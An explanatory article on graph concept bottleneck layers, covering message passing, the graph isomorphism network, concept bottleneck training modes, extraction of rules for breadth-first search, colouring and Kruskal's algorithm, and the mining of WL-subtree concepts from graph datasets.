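# Graph concept bottleneck layers: explaining how graph neural networks combine substructures into predictions

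## What are a concept bottleneck, a graph neural network and combinatorial reasoning?

A graph concept bottleneck layer is a layer of a graph neural network in which every unit holds a score for one concept, a named property of the input such as "this molecule contains a purine ring". The network computes its answer using only these scores.

Graph neural networks (GNNs) are neural networks for data made up of items and the links between them, such as molecules, social networks and citation networks. They often predict well, but their internal values have no labels, so a chemist who inspects them learns little about why a network put a molecule in a particular class. A bottleneck layer supplies named concepts. In *Algorithmic Concept-based Explainable Reasoning*, Georgiev, Barbiero and colleagues (2021) put such a layer into a GNN, which they say had not been done before. They chose the concepts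 by hand and used them to extract the rules of classical graph algorithms. In the preprint *Revealing Combinatorial Reasoning of GNNs via Graph Concept Bottleneck Layer*, Niu, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead take small substructures from the data as concepts and use the layer to study how a GNN combines them into a prediction.

### Graphs and message passing

A labelled graph consists of nodes, edges that connect pairs of nodes, and a label for each node. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms, the edges are bonds, and the labels are chemical elements. A neural network takes each label as a vector, which is a list of numbers. If carbon and oxygen are the only elements, (1, 0) can stand for carbon and (0, 1) for oxygen.

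Node classification assigns a class to each node, for example whether a search algorithm has already visited it. Graph classification assigns one class to the whole graph, for example whether a molecule blocks a certain enzyme.

GNNs do both by message passing. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) describes a general scheme in which each round has two steps. Every node first aggregates its neighbours' vectors into one vector, then combines the result with its own vector. After k rounds, a node's vector depends only on the nodes within k steps of it. For graph classification, a last step, called the readout or pooling, merges all node vectors into one vector for the graph.

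An example graph is a ring of three carbon atoms with an oxygen atom attached to one of them (the skeleton of cyclopropanone, without its hydrogens). With a simple rule for one round, a node's new vector is its old vector plus the old vectors of its neighbours.

| Node | Neighbours | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (carbon) | 2, 3 | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | (9, 1) |
| 2 (carbon) | 1, 3 | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | (9, 1) |
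| 3 (carbon) | 1, 2, 4 | (1, 0) | (3, 1) | (10, 2) |
| 4 (oxygen) | 3 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (4, 2) |
| Sum over nodes | | (3, 1) | (10, 2) | (32, 6) |

Node 3 starts as (1, 0), and adding two carbons and one oxygen gives (3, 1). The oxygen is two steps from node 1, so node 1's oxygen entry is still zero after round 1 and first becomes nonzero in round 2. Nodes 1 and 2 are in mirror positions in the molecule, so their vectors will stay identical however many more rounds are run.

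### The graph isomorphism network and the test behind it

Plain addition loses information. A carbon whose only neighbour is an oxygen ends round 1 at (1, 1), and so does an oxygen whose only neighbour is a carbon. The graph isomorphism network (GIN), which Xu and colleagues designed and which Niu and colleagues use as the body of their model, repairs this with the update

new vector of v = MLP( (1 + ε) × old vector of v + sum of the old vectors of v's neighbours ).

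An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small ordinary neural network, and ε is a number that the designer fixes or training adjusts. If ε = 0.5 and we leave out the MLP, the carbon's vector becomes (1.5, 1) and the oxygen's becomes (1, 1.5).

Summing over the neighbours also preserves information about how many there are of each kind. Some popular GNNs average instead, which gives the same result for two carbon neighbours as for three. Others take the maximum, which ignores how often a label occurs. For its readout, GIN adds up the node vectors after every round and joins the sums into one vector. In the example this gives (3, 1, 10, 2, 32, 6), which includes information about both small and large neighbourhoods.

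Xu and colleagues derived this design from the Weisfeiler-Leman (WL) test, a 1968 procedure for checking whether two graphs are isomorphic, meaning identical except for the names of their nodes. No known polynomial-time algorithm decides this for every pair of graphs. The WL test is fast but doesn't settle every case. In each round, it gives every node a new label that encodes the node's current label and all its neighbours' labels, including repeats. Two nodes get the same new label only if both parts match. If the two graphs have different collections of labels after any round, they are not isomorphic.

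An open chain of three carbons that ends in an oxygen starts with the same labels as the ring above, three carbon and one oxygen. After one round, the ring has two nodes labelled "carbon next to two carbons" and one labelled "carbon next to two carbons and an oxygen". The chain has one "carbon next to two carbons", one "carbon next to one carbon" and one "carbon next to a carbon and an oxygen". The two collections of labels differ, so the test distinguishes the graphs.

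A round of this test has nearly the same form as a round of message passing. Xu and colleagues proved that no message-passing GNN can distinguish two graphs that the WL test fails to distinguish. They also proved that a GNN can match the test if it has enough layers and if its update and its readout always give different outputs for different inputs. GIN meets these conditions as long as the node labels come from a countable set. The test fails to distinguish some pairs of regular graphs (graphs in which every node has the same number of neighbours), so message-passing GNNs fail on them too. Some networks can distinguish graphs that the test cannot, but they require more computation, as *The expressive power of pooling in Graph Neural Networks* (2023) notes.

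After k rounds, a node's WL label represents a tree of height k, built by unfolding the node's neighbourhood step by step. The same node can appear in this tree several times. These WL-subtrees are the substructures that Niu and colleagues use as concepts. The WL test only determines whether two subtrees are identical, but a GNN can also learn to give similar subtrees similar vectors.

### The concept bottleneck

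The concept bottleneck comes from work on images. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) starts with the example of a radiologist who grades arthritis in a knee x-ray. She reasons in terms such as "bone spur" and "narrow joint space", but an ordinary network goes straight from pixels to a grade and gives her no such terms. The paper's model therefore has two functions. The function g maps the input x to a list of scores, one per concept, and the function f maps those scores to the answer, so the prediction is f(g(x)). For training, a radiologist or other annotator must supply a label, the target value, for every concept in every example. At test time the model computes the scores itself. Converting an existing network only requires resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a term to the training loss that penalises the distance between scores and labels.

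There are three ways to train the pair.

- In independent training, g learns to predict the concept labels and f learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels. The two parts meet only at test time, when f receives the imperfect scores of g.
- In sequential training, g learns first and then stays fixed, and f learns from the scores that g produces.
- In joint training, f and g learn together by minimising (error in the answer) + λ × (error in the concepts). A large λ holds the scores close to their labels, and as λ shrinks towards zero the model turns into an ordinary network.

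Koh and colleagues compared these on 36,369 knee x-rays with 10 concepts, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts such as wing colour.

| Training | Knee grade (0 to 3), root mean square error | Bird species, share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

"Concept Bottleneck Models" describes the bottlenecks as comparable in accuracy to the ordinary network. That is fair for the knee X-rays, but on the bird photos the bottleneck lowers accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Joint training loses the least because it can adjust the concepts to suit the task.

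The bottleneck allows intervention, in which someone changes a concept score by hand and observes the new prediction. On the knee x-rays, replacing the scores of two concepts with the true values lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten replaced, independent training did best, since its f had learned from true values. Intervention can also fail. In a joint model with λ = 0.01, training had put nearly all the weight on the answer, and the values in the concept units no longer matched the concepts they were named after. Replacing those values with the true ones made the knee predictions slightly worse.

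Two details about intervention also matter for graphs. First, intervention on the knee model helped less when f was a single linear layer instead of a small three-layer network, though accuracy before intervention was about the same. Koh and colleagues had no explanation for this, and Niu and colleagues use a single linear layer. Second, a score in a classifier is often a raw number with no natural value for "true". For the birds, Koh and colleagues had to choose values, so they used the 95th percentile of the training scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent".

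An intervention of this kind changes only a number in the model, so correcting the swelling score can improve the prediction even if swelling predicts arthritis without causing it.

Researchers disagree about which training mode to prefer. Koh and colleagues favoured joint training. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports that neither joint nor sequential training gives a model everything a concept bottleneck is supposed to provide, and that the concepts did not appear to correspond to anything meaningful in the input. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) says that independent training keeps concepts closest to their human meaning but lowers accuracy. It describes sequential training as a compromise that reduces concept leakage, in which the concept scores carry information about the answer beyond what the concepts' names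 state.

For graphs, the function g is a GNN. Georgiev and colleagues give each node scores for concepts such as "has been visited" and "has a visited neighbour". Niu and colleagues give each graph one score per selected substructure. They train the GNN and the linear layer jointly, with a penalty that pushes the linear layer's weights towards zero so that the decision depends on few concepts.

### Combinatorial reasoning, hard rules and soft rules

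The phrase "combinatorial reasoning" was in use before the graph bottleneck. In *GRAPHTRAIL*, Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues (2024) complain that most explanation methods deal with one graph at a time and so miss how a GNN combines patterns into a single rule across many graphs. Niu and colleagues define combinatorial reasoning as the process inside the model that finds discrete structural patterns, evaluates them and combines them into one decision rule that holds across a collection of graphs. They add that this goes beyond statistical correlation and that the rule could, in principle, be written as a Boolean formula over substructures. These added claims are much stronger than the definition. A network that merely adds up evidence from many patterns fits the definition, but experiments are needed to test whether a short formula captures what it does.

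A rule can be hard or soft. A hard rule is a Boolean formula that is true or false depending on which concepts are present. A soft rule is a weighted sum of concept scores, and the model predicts the class with the largest sum.

Two classes can use the same two substructures. Niu and colleagues use DHFR, a dataset of molecules in two classes, and match two of their concepts to a purine ring and a pteridine ring, both double rings of carbon and nitrogen. In GCBM-E, the version of their model that computes concept labels from learned embeddings, these two concepts contribute 0.384p + 0.188q to class 0 and −0.011p + 0.094q to class 1, where p is the purine score and q is the pteridine score. The difference in favour of class 0 is 0.395p + 0.094q, so a unit of purine score counts about four times as much as a unit of pteridine score.

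Suppose the model's other concepts give class 1 a lead of 0.2. The soft rule then predicts class 0 when 0.395p + 0.094q exceeds 0.2. The hard rule predicts class 0 if the molecule has a purine ring AND a pteridine ring, where any score above 0.1 counts as present. The hard rule and the four molecules below are invented.

| Molecule | p | q | Hard rule | 0.395p + 0.094q | Soft rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
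| A | 0.60 | 0 | class 1 | 0.237 | class 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.60 | class 1 | 0.056 | class 1 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 | class 0 | 0.220 | class 0 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.30 | class 0 | 0.147 | class 1 |

Under the soft rule, molecule A's purine score alone is enough to put it in class 0. The hard rule does not distinguish C from D, but the soft rule does, and it also shows how close C came to the threshold. Niu and colleagues claim this as the advantage of soft rules, which quantify each concept's contribution. The hard rule is easier to state and to check against a textbook. It can also express combinations that a single weighted sum cannot. For example, no choice of two weights and a threshold yields "one ring or the other but not both". Armgaan and colleagues include this operator, called exclusive or, among the building blocks of their formulas.

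### What an explanation covers, and when it is made

Most methods for explaining GNNs take a single graph and return the part of it, usually a subgraph, that most influenced the network's prediction. Explanations of a whole class, which have to hold for every graph the network assigns to that class, came later. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, lists only one method that produces them for GNNs, XGNN. It generates a graph that the network assigns strongly to a given class. Armgaan and colleagues object that this graph may not occur in the data and is not a rule. Their own method returns one Boolean formula per class, which should be true of the graphs the network assigns to that class and false of all others. A bottleneck with a linear layer can explain both classes and single predictions. Its weights are the same for every graph, so they describe the class as a whole,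 and multiplying a concept's weight by its score for one graph gives that concept's contribution to the prediction.

Explanations can also be either post hoc or built in. A post hoc explanation describes a network that has already been trained, without changing it. A built-in explanation is part of the computation that produces the answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) classifies most explanation methods for GNNs as post hoc explanations of single predictions. According to *On Logic-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, explanations that use logical rules have also been mostly post hoc. The paper proposes a GIN with logic layers inside it as a built-in alternative.

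Niu and colleagues argue for the built-in kind because a post hoc formula is a surrogate that approximates the network and may miss what it does. Koh and colleagues offer some evidence from images. They tried to recover the concepts from an ordinary trained network by fitting a linear function to its internal activations. The average concept error was 0.68 on the knee x-rays, against 0.53 for the bottleneck models, and 9% on the birds, against 3%.

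Armgaan and colleagues point out that post hoc methods and concept bottlenecks do different jobs. A post hoc method explains an existing black box, whereas a bottleneck replaces it with another network, designed to predict only from a weighted sum of concept scores. A bottleneck model therefore doesn't directly explain a trained GNN that is already in use.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Any explanation can be judged by its faithfulness and its plausibility, which people easily confuse. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it identifies what the model used, and plausible to the extent that it matches what a human expert expects. For example, if an explanation attributes a network's prediction to a purine ring and a biochemist agrees, the explanation is plausible, but the biochemist's agreement is not evidence that the network used the ring.

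Faithfulness and plausibility differ most clearly when a model has learned something wrong. *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts*, which introduced a post hoc method called GLGExplainer, reports formulas that follow the model closely enough to expose some incorrect rules it had learned. Such a formula is faithful but implausible, and a developer looking for faults would want it. A plausible explanation that misrepresents the model is more dangerous, because its agreement with textbook knowledge gives nobody a reason to look further.

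A bottleneck guarantees that an explanation is partly faithful, because the model computes its answer from the scores and the weights. But the score labelled "purine ring" may not reliably indicate whether a purine ring is present.

### Similar names for different models

Several models in the literature have nearly identical names. Niu and colleagues call theirs Graph Concept Bottleneck Models, or GCBMs. In *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models*, Xu, Weng and colleagues (2025) use the same name, abbreviated to Graph CBMs, for models that classify images. They are a different group from the one that developed GIN. They object that ordinary concept bottlenecks neglect the links between concepts, although "fur" and "whiskers" in a photograph make "tail" more likely. So they treat each image concept as a node, learn the edges between concepts from data, and pass messages along those edges before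 the model predicts a class. The graph is inside the model and the input is a photograph, so the method does not explain networks that take graphs as input. Niu and colleagues also mention this difference.

*Exploring Concept Subspace for Self-explainable Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a third model, the Graph Concept Bottleneck (GCB). It does take graphs as input, but graphs whose nodes carry text, such as a citation network in which each node is a paper. A language model proposes phrases to use as concepts, and a concept score measures how close the vector of a node's neighbourhood is to the vector of a phrase. Han and colleagues chose phrases because most built-in explanations for GNNs are subgraphs, which people without expert knowledge often cannot interpret.

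## How can a bottleneck recover the rules of a graph algorithm?

Graph algorithms are a convenient test for a concept bottleneck because the correct rule is already known, so anyone can check the layer's formula for breadth-first search against a textbook. There is no textbook rule for which molecules block an enzyme. Georgiev and colleagues ran this test on three algorithms in 2021, and the work appeared at the AAAI conference the following year.

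This work belongs to the field of neural algorithmic reasoning, which *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2021) describes as the art of building neural networks that can execute algorithmic computation. In the step-by-step version that Georgiev and colleagues use, a GNN receives the algorithm's state before a step and learns to predict the state after it. Such networks often work on graphs much larger than those in their training data, but people can't tell what rule a network follows by inspecting it.

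### The algorithms and their concepts

Breadth-first search explores a graph from a starting node. In each step it visits every neighbour of the nodes it has already visited.

Parallel colouring gives each node a colour that none of its neighbours has. Every node has a random priority. In each step, an uncoloured node with a higher priority than all its uncoloured neighbours takes the first colour not used by any neighbour.

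Kruskal's algorithm finds a minimum spanning tree, which is a set of edges that connects all the nodes with the lowest total weight. It goes through the edges from lightest to heaviest and keeps an edge only if the edges kept so far do not connect its two ends.

| Algorithm | Concepts | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | hasBeenVisited, hasVisitedNeighbours | for each node: visited or not |
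| Parallel colouring | isColored, hasPriority, color1Seen to color5Seen | for each node: one of five colours, or none |
| Kruskal's | lighterEdgesVisited, nodesInSameSet, edgeInMst | for each edge: in the tree or not |

Georgiev and colleagues picked these concepts by asking which properties of a node and its neighbourhood each algorithm uses, and let the network learn how the concepts combine. The concept labels took no extra work to produce because all the data came from running the algorithm, which fixes the correct value of every concept at every step.

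### From the input to the output

For one step of the algorithm, the computation at each node is

z = encoder(x, h_old)
h = processor(z, edges)
c = σ( concept decoder(z, h) )
y = output decoder(c).

Here x is the node's state before the step, such as 1 for "visited" and 0 for "not visited", and h_old is the vector that the node kept from the previous step. The encoder turns the two into a vector z. The processor is a message-passing GNN that takes the maximum over the messages from a node's neighbours. The concept decoder computes one number per concept, and the logistic function σ squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1. The output decoder sees only these scores. (The naming in the paper varies: its main text uses "concept decoder" for the last function, which turns concepts into outputs.)

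A separate termination network determines whether to run another step. It passes the new outputs y and the vectors h through the encoder and processor once more to preview the next state. PrediNet, an architecture designed to represent combinations of simple statements, then merges the node vectors into one vector for the graph. The network uses this vector to compute a probability of continuing, and another step runs if the probability exceeds 0.5. Georgiev and colleagues first tried averaging the node vectors but found it insufficient, because a single node may be the only reason to continue and averaging dilutes its contribution.

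Kruskal's algorithm requires an extra module to find the lightest edge not yet considered and another to track which nodes are already connected. There is no termination network, since the algorithm always takes as many steps as there are edges.

The network is trained jointly, by minimising the sum of the errors in the concepts, the outputs and the decision to stop. Training also uses teacher forcing, which means each training step starts from the correct state of the algorithm, even if the network got the previous step wrong.

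### One step of breadth-first search by hand

In an example graph with five nodes, A is connected to B and C, B is also connected to D, and E has no edges. The search starts at A. Georgiev and colleagues add an edge from every node to itself, so each node receives its own state along with its neighbours' messages. A visited node therefore counts as its own visited neighbour.

| Node | hasBeenVisited | hasVisitedNeighbours | Visited after the step |
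|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | yes |
| B | 0 | 1 | yes |
| C | 0 | 1 | yes |
| D | 0 | 0 | no |
| E | 0 | 0 | no |

The last column is identical to hasVisitedNeighbours. In the second step D has a visited neighbour, B, and becomes visited too. The search then stops, because no edge leads to E.

### Reading off the formulas

Georgiev and colleagues extract a formula with a software library that treats the output decoder as a Boolean function and writes out its truth table. A cut-off turns each concept score into true or false. Each example then gives one row of the table, which is an AND of all the concepts, with a NOT in front of those that are false. Using OR to join all the rows that lead to the same class gives a formula in disjunctive normal form, which the standard Quine–McCluskey algorithm then shortens.

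In the example, two different rows lead to "visited":

(hasBeenVisited AND hasVisitedNeighbours) OR (NOT hasBeenVisited AND hasVisitedNeighbours).

hasBeenVisited makes no difference here, so the formula simplifies to hasVisitedNeighbours. Only one row leads to "not visited", and it gives NOT hasBeenVisited AND NOT hasVisitedNeighbours. Georgiev and colleagues report exactly these two formulas in all five of their training runs.

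The second formula could be shortened to NOT hasVisitedNeighbours. The added self-edges make it impossible for a visited node to have no visited neighbour, so the table has no row for that case, and without that row the procedure cannot drop hasBeenVisited. The redundant condition is harmless because it holds whenever the other one does.

Missing rows matter more in colouring, where seven concepts allow 128 combinations and the training data may not contain them all. Georgiev and colleagues added two measures there to make the output decoder use few concepts. The first is an L1 penalty, a term in the training loss proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the decoder's weights, which drives many weights towards zero. The second is pruning at epoch 2,000 of 3,000, when they add up each concept's absolute first-layer weights and remove every concept whose total is less than half the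 largest. If three concepts had totals of 4.0, 2.5 and 1.2, they would remove the third.

The resulting formula for colour 2 has two parts. An uncoloured node gets colour 2 if it has priority and its neighbours include colour 1 but not colour 2. A node also has colour 2 if it is already coloured, lacks priority, and has colour 1 but not colour 2 among its neighbours. The second part infers the node's existing colour from its neighbours because isColored doesn't record which colour a node has. This is possible because a node takes a colour only when all earlier colours are present among its neighbours, and no neighbour may take the same colour later.

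### Finding the stopping rule by enumeration

The stopping rule depends on the whole graph, but the concepts describe individual nodes. Georgiev and colleagues therefore assumed that each algorithm continues as long as some node has a particular combination of concept values, and they searched for that combination by brute force. For every step in the training data, they listed the combinations present among the nodes after the step and noted whether the algorithm continued. They accepted a combination if it was present after every step where the algorithm continued and absent whenever the algorithm stopped. If several combinations qualified, they chose the one with the fewest concepts.

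Two concepts give eight candidates, since a candidate can require each concept to be true, require it to be false or leave it out, but can't leave out both. The nodes in the five-node graph have the following values of (hasBeenVisited, hasVisitedNeighbours).

| | A | B | C | D | E | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After step 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | continues |
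| After step 2 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | stops |

"Some node is unvisited" fails, because E is still unvisited when the search stops. "Some node has a visited neighbour" also fails, because it is still true at the end. The only candidate that passes is (0, 1), an unvisited node with a visited neighbour, and this is the rule Georgiev and colleagues report. The result depends on the training graphs. If every graph were connected, "some node is unvisited" would fit equally well, and it would be chosen because it uses fewer concepts.

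The same search over the raw inputs would find nothing here. After both steps the graph contains some visited and some unvisited nodes, so the inputs alone aren't enough to tell whether the graph search should continue or stop.

Brute-force search needs much more computation as concepts are added, because k concepts give 3^k − 1 candidates. The seven colouring concepts give 2,186. The search finds a short rule for colouring, which is to continue while some node is uncoloured.

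### How accurate the networks and formulas were

Georgiev and colleagues trained networks for breadth-first search on 700 graphs of seven types, including grids, trees and random graphs. For colouring, they used 800 graphs in which every node has five neighbours. All of these graphs had 20 nodes. For Kruskal's algorithm, they trained on graphs with only 8 nodes because of memory limits. They tested every network on graphs with 20, 50 and 100 nodes and repeated each training run five times.

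The ordinary network, the bottleneck network and the formulas all scored 100% on breadth-first search at every graph size. The table below gives the results for the other two algorithms at 100 nodes, as percentages with standard deviations. In the last column, the extracted formula replaces the network's output decoder or its termination network.

| | No bottleneck | Bottleneck | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
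| Colouring, average over steps | 97.92 ± 1.50 | 98.92 ± 0.59 | 98.93 ± 0.59 |
| Colouring, last step | 99.13 ± 0.29 | 99.10 ± 0.22 | 99.08 ± 0.19 |
| Colouring, decision to stop | 95.08 ± 2.89 | 98.59 ± 0.77 | 98.48 ± 0.74 |
| Kruskal's, average over steps | 94.68 ± 0.10 | 95.27 ± 0.59 | 95.25 ± 0.54 |
| Kruskal's, last step | 86.69 ± 4.28 | 91.29 ± 0.86 | 91.15 ± 0.60 |

The bottleneck did not measurably reduce accuracy in colouring, where the difference at the last step is far smaller than the variation between runs. In Kruskal's algorithm, its accuracy was 4.6 percentage points higher than the ordinary network's. But the ordinary network's runs varied a lot, and the two networks were nearly equal on 20-node graphs (94.00% against 93.70%), which weakens the evidence for an advantage. The bottleneck network also learned from concept labels, which may have helped more than the layer itself.

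The formulas did almost as well as the decoders they replaced. Georgiev and colleagues put the drop in accuracy at no more than 5 to 6%, but in their tables it never exceeds 0.3 percentage points. These figures measure how often the network and the formula each match the correct answer, not how often they match each other. Still, two predictors that are each right about 99.1% of the time must agree on at least 98.2% of nodes. For Kruskal's last step, the same reasoning guarantees only 82% agreement, though the true figure is probably much higher.

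Most colouring errors seem to come from one concept, hasPriority. Whenever its accuracy dropped during training, so did the accuracy of nearly all the other concepts, since a node that takes its colour too early changes the information its neighbours receive. Georgiev and colleagues tested this explanation by training a network that always received the correct value of hasPriority, and its concept accuracy became almost perfect.

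### Accurate formulas with the wrong rule

Georgiev and colleagues also trained the colouring network without the L1 penalty and pruning. Accuracy hardly changed (the formulas scored 98.93% on the last step at 100 nodes), but the formulas got worse. With the penalty and pruning, the rule for an uncoloured node was NOT isColored AND NOT hasPriority in all five runs. Without them, one run produced a rule with two alternatives that also referred to colours 1, 2, 4 and 5.

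Some of these formulas are wrong. In two of the five runs, part of the rule for colour 5 required a node with priority to see colours 2, 3 and 4 but omitted colour 1, so the formula gives colour 5 to nodes that see 2, 3 and 4 but not 1, which should take colour 1. Such nodes are evidently too rare in the test graphs to affect the score much. A formula accuracy near 99% therefore doesn't prove that the formula matches the algorithm's rule, and the error is visible here only because the correct rule was known. With regularisation, all the rules were concise in four of the five runs, and in the fifth the rule for colour 2 had one superfluous clause.

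### What the recovery proves

The concept labels were enough to recover the rules before any GNN was trained. Georgiev and colleagues fitted decision trees, which classify by a sequence of yes-or-no questions, to the correct concept values and outputs. In all three cases, the tree followed the algorithm's logic and separated the classes perfectly. Breadth-first search required no combination of concepts because the answer is one of the two concepts.

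The GNN's contribution is to compute those concepts from a graph, including graphs five times larger than the ones it trained on. The results for colouring and Kruskal's algorithm also show that the output decoder can learn a correct combination of several concepts and that the extraction procedure can find it. This is a useful check on the method, but it isn't evidence that a bottleneck would discover an unknown rule, because a person who doesn't know the rule doesn't know which concepts to label.

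A harder test would add irrelevant concepts and check whether the formulas leave them out. The experiments already include one such concept by accident, color5Seen. Georgiev and colleagues found from the colouring tree that it was never needed, since a node that sees the first four colours can only take the fifth. The regularised formulas omit it, but the unregularised formulas for colour 5 still include it.

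The formulas also describe only part of the network's computation. The termination network takes the processor's vectors as input instead of the concept scores, so its decision bypasses the bottleneck. The enumerated stopping rule comes from records of when the algorithm itself stopped, so the rule describes when breadth-first search should stop, and the network may reach the same decision in another way. The vector h also passes from each step to the next without going through the concepts. Within a step, the output depends only on the concept scores, but those scores can depend on anything stored in h.

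### Shortest paths and discrete states

Georgiev and colleagues left out shortest-path algorithms because these algorithms' rules need arithmetic, and true-or-false concepts can't express a sum or a minimum. The Bellman-Ford algorithm, for example, updates a node's distance from the source by adding the length of each incoming edge to the distance of the neighbour it comes from and keeping the smallest sum.

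*Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) avoids this by storing numbers such as distances separately from the node's state. The network only selects an operation for each number: keep it, increase it by one, or pass it along an edge to be added. The numbers can influence which neighbour a node attends to only by breaking ties. Everything else that a node or edge carries from one step to the next must be one of a fixed, finite set of states. This closes the route that h leaves open in the earlier design.

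After training on graphs of at most 16 nodes, the network got every node right on all six tasks, including shortest paths and breadth-first search, in tests on graphs of up to 1,600 nodes. An ordinary GIN got 36.9% of nodes right on shortest paths at 1,600 nodes and solved no graph completely. Without the discrete states, the new network did no better than the ordinary ones.

Because the number of states is finite, the networks can also be checked more thoroughly than with a test set. Each node receives exactly one message per step, so its next state depends on a limited number of combinations of state and message. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova checked these transitions and how their trained networks choose a neighbour, and concluded that the networks execute the algorithms correctly on graphs of any size. Georgiev and colleagues have no comparable guarantee beyond the graphs they tested.

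Other researchers have studied Bellman-Ford in networks without discrete states. *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (2025) reports that a GNN trained with an L1 penalty converged to a sparse implementation of the algorithm, while the same network without the penalty did not appear to. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) proves an error bound for networks with K layers and a suitable regularisation term. If the loss on a particular set of K + 1 training examples is within ε of its minimum, for ε below 1/2, the network computes every K-step distance x with an error of at most ε(x + 1), however large the graph. In both cases the penalty affects what the network computes, whereas in colouring it mainly simplified the formulas.

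### Does step-by-step supervision make a network follow the algorithm?

Two studies from 2026 give reasons for doubt. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, trained a standard GNN on insertion sort, which moves one item at a time into its place. As in Georgiev and colleagues' work, the training data included labels for the intermediate states, called hints. The error on the final answer fell quickly, but the error on the hints barely changed. The network had learned some shortcut to the sorted list. When the researchers decoded its vectors early, 32 of 64 sequences were already in order at step 4, although insertion sort finished none of them before step 14.

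Concept accuracy in the graph bottleneck was far higher than the hint accuracy here, so this exact failure did not occur there. But high accuracy does not show how a network computes its answer. He, Jenne and colleagues (2026), in *MINAR*, trained a GNN to compute shortest distances and, in parallel, to tell which nodes breadth-first search can reach. It scored 100% on reachability, on test graphs that were mostly much larger than the training graphs. They traced the few connections responsible and found that the reachability output was −0.2927 times the network's internal distance value, plus 2.6463. The network was checking whether the distance was small and made no separate search. A bottleneck would not rule this out, since a score named hasVisitedNeighbours could be correct on every test graph and still be computed from a distance.

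Mylonas and Spyropoulos then built a sorter with discrete states that sorted sequences of 128 items perfectly after training on sequences of 16. They supplied the result of every comparison, the six possible states of a node and the correct state at every step. But it sorted no sequences correctly, even at the training length, until they also supervised a signal marking when the current item had reached its place. They acknowledge that the sorter's reliability depends on how much of the solution the designers provide in advance.

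Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also trained networks on breadth-first search with a fixed number of states but no labels for them. None reached a perfect score. The best networks used their k states to mark how far a node is from the start, which works only up to distance k. For molecules, no algorithm exists to supply step-by-step labels, and Niu and colleagues mine their concepts from the graphs instead.

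## How is a bottleneck layer built from mined substructures?

The method of Niu and colleagues starts from nothing more than a set of graphs with known classes. Nobody has to name a concept in advance. The procedure has five steps:

1. List every WL-subtree that occurs in the graphs, separately for each height.
2. Rank the subtrees of each height by how well they separate the classes, and keep the best 64 as concepts.
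3. Compute a label for every concept in every graph.
4. Train a GNN to predict these labels.
5. Classify the graph with a sparse linear layer that receives only the predicted scores.

The two versions of the model differ in step 3. GCBM computes the labels from counts, and GCBM-E computes them from vectors that a small language model has learned.

### Listing the subtrees

The listing procedure comes from *Weisfeiler-Lehman Graph Kernels* (Shervashidze, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2011), which uses the WL test to compare graphs by their parts. Its version of the relabelling combines a node's label and the sorted labels of its neighbours into a string, then gives each distinct string one short new label for the whole dataset.

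For example, a dataset could contain two graphs, the ring of three carbons with an oxygen attached and the open chain of three carbons ending in an oxygen. If carbon is labeled 1 and oxygen 2, the first round gives five distinct subtrees of height 1.

| Subtree | String | New label | Count in the ring | Count in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon next to two carbons | 1,11 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Carbon next to two carbons and an oxygen | 1,112 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
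| Oxygen next to a carbon | 2,1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Carbon next to one carbon | 1,1 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Carbon next to a carbon and an oxygen | 1,12 | 7 | 0 | 1 |

The second round uses the new labels. Node 1 of the ring now has label 3, and its neighbours have labels 3 and 4, so its string is 3,34. The label for that string stands for a tree of height 2 with eight positions, although the molecule has only four atoms. Node 1 is the root and also appears below each of its two neighbours. Shervashidze and colleagues treat such repeats as distinct nodes and call the result a subtree pattern, to distinguish it from a strict subtree, in which each node occurs once.

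Every node is the root of exactly one subtree at each height, so the counts for one height add up to the number of nodes in the graph. Two nodes with different labels never get the same label in a later round. The list of distinct subtrees, which Niu and colleagues call the vocabulary, therefore never shrinks as the height increases, and tall subtrees tend to be rare.

The survey *Graph Kernels* (2019) explains that this method checks only whether the neighbourhoods of two nodes match exactly, whereas an older one compared all matching subsets of the neighbourhoods. If two molecules share a ring system but differ in one atom next to it, the ring atoms near that position have different subtrees in the two molecules, and GCBM treats those subtrees as unrelated concepts.

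In many social networks the nodes have no labels. Shervashidze and colleagues suggest using each node's degree, its number of neighbours, as its initial label. A concept from such a network describes a pattern of connections, for example a person with five contacts, each of whom also has five contacts.

### Choosing 64 concepts per height

Niu and colleagues rank the subtrees by information gain, which is how much knowing whether a graph contains the subtree reduces uncertainty about the graph's class, on average. The uncertainty is measured by entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of graphs in each class. Entropy is 1 bit for two equally common classes and 0 if all graphs belong to one class.

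Suppose there are eight graphs, four in class 0 and four in class 1, so the entropy starts at 1 bit. A subtree occurs in three graphs of class 0 and one of class 1. The four graphs that contain it split 3 to 1 and the four that lack it split 1 to 3, so each group has an entropy of 0.811 bits. The average remaining entropy is therefore 0.811 bits, and the information gain is about 0.19 bits.
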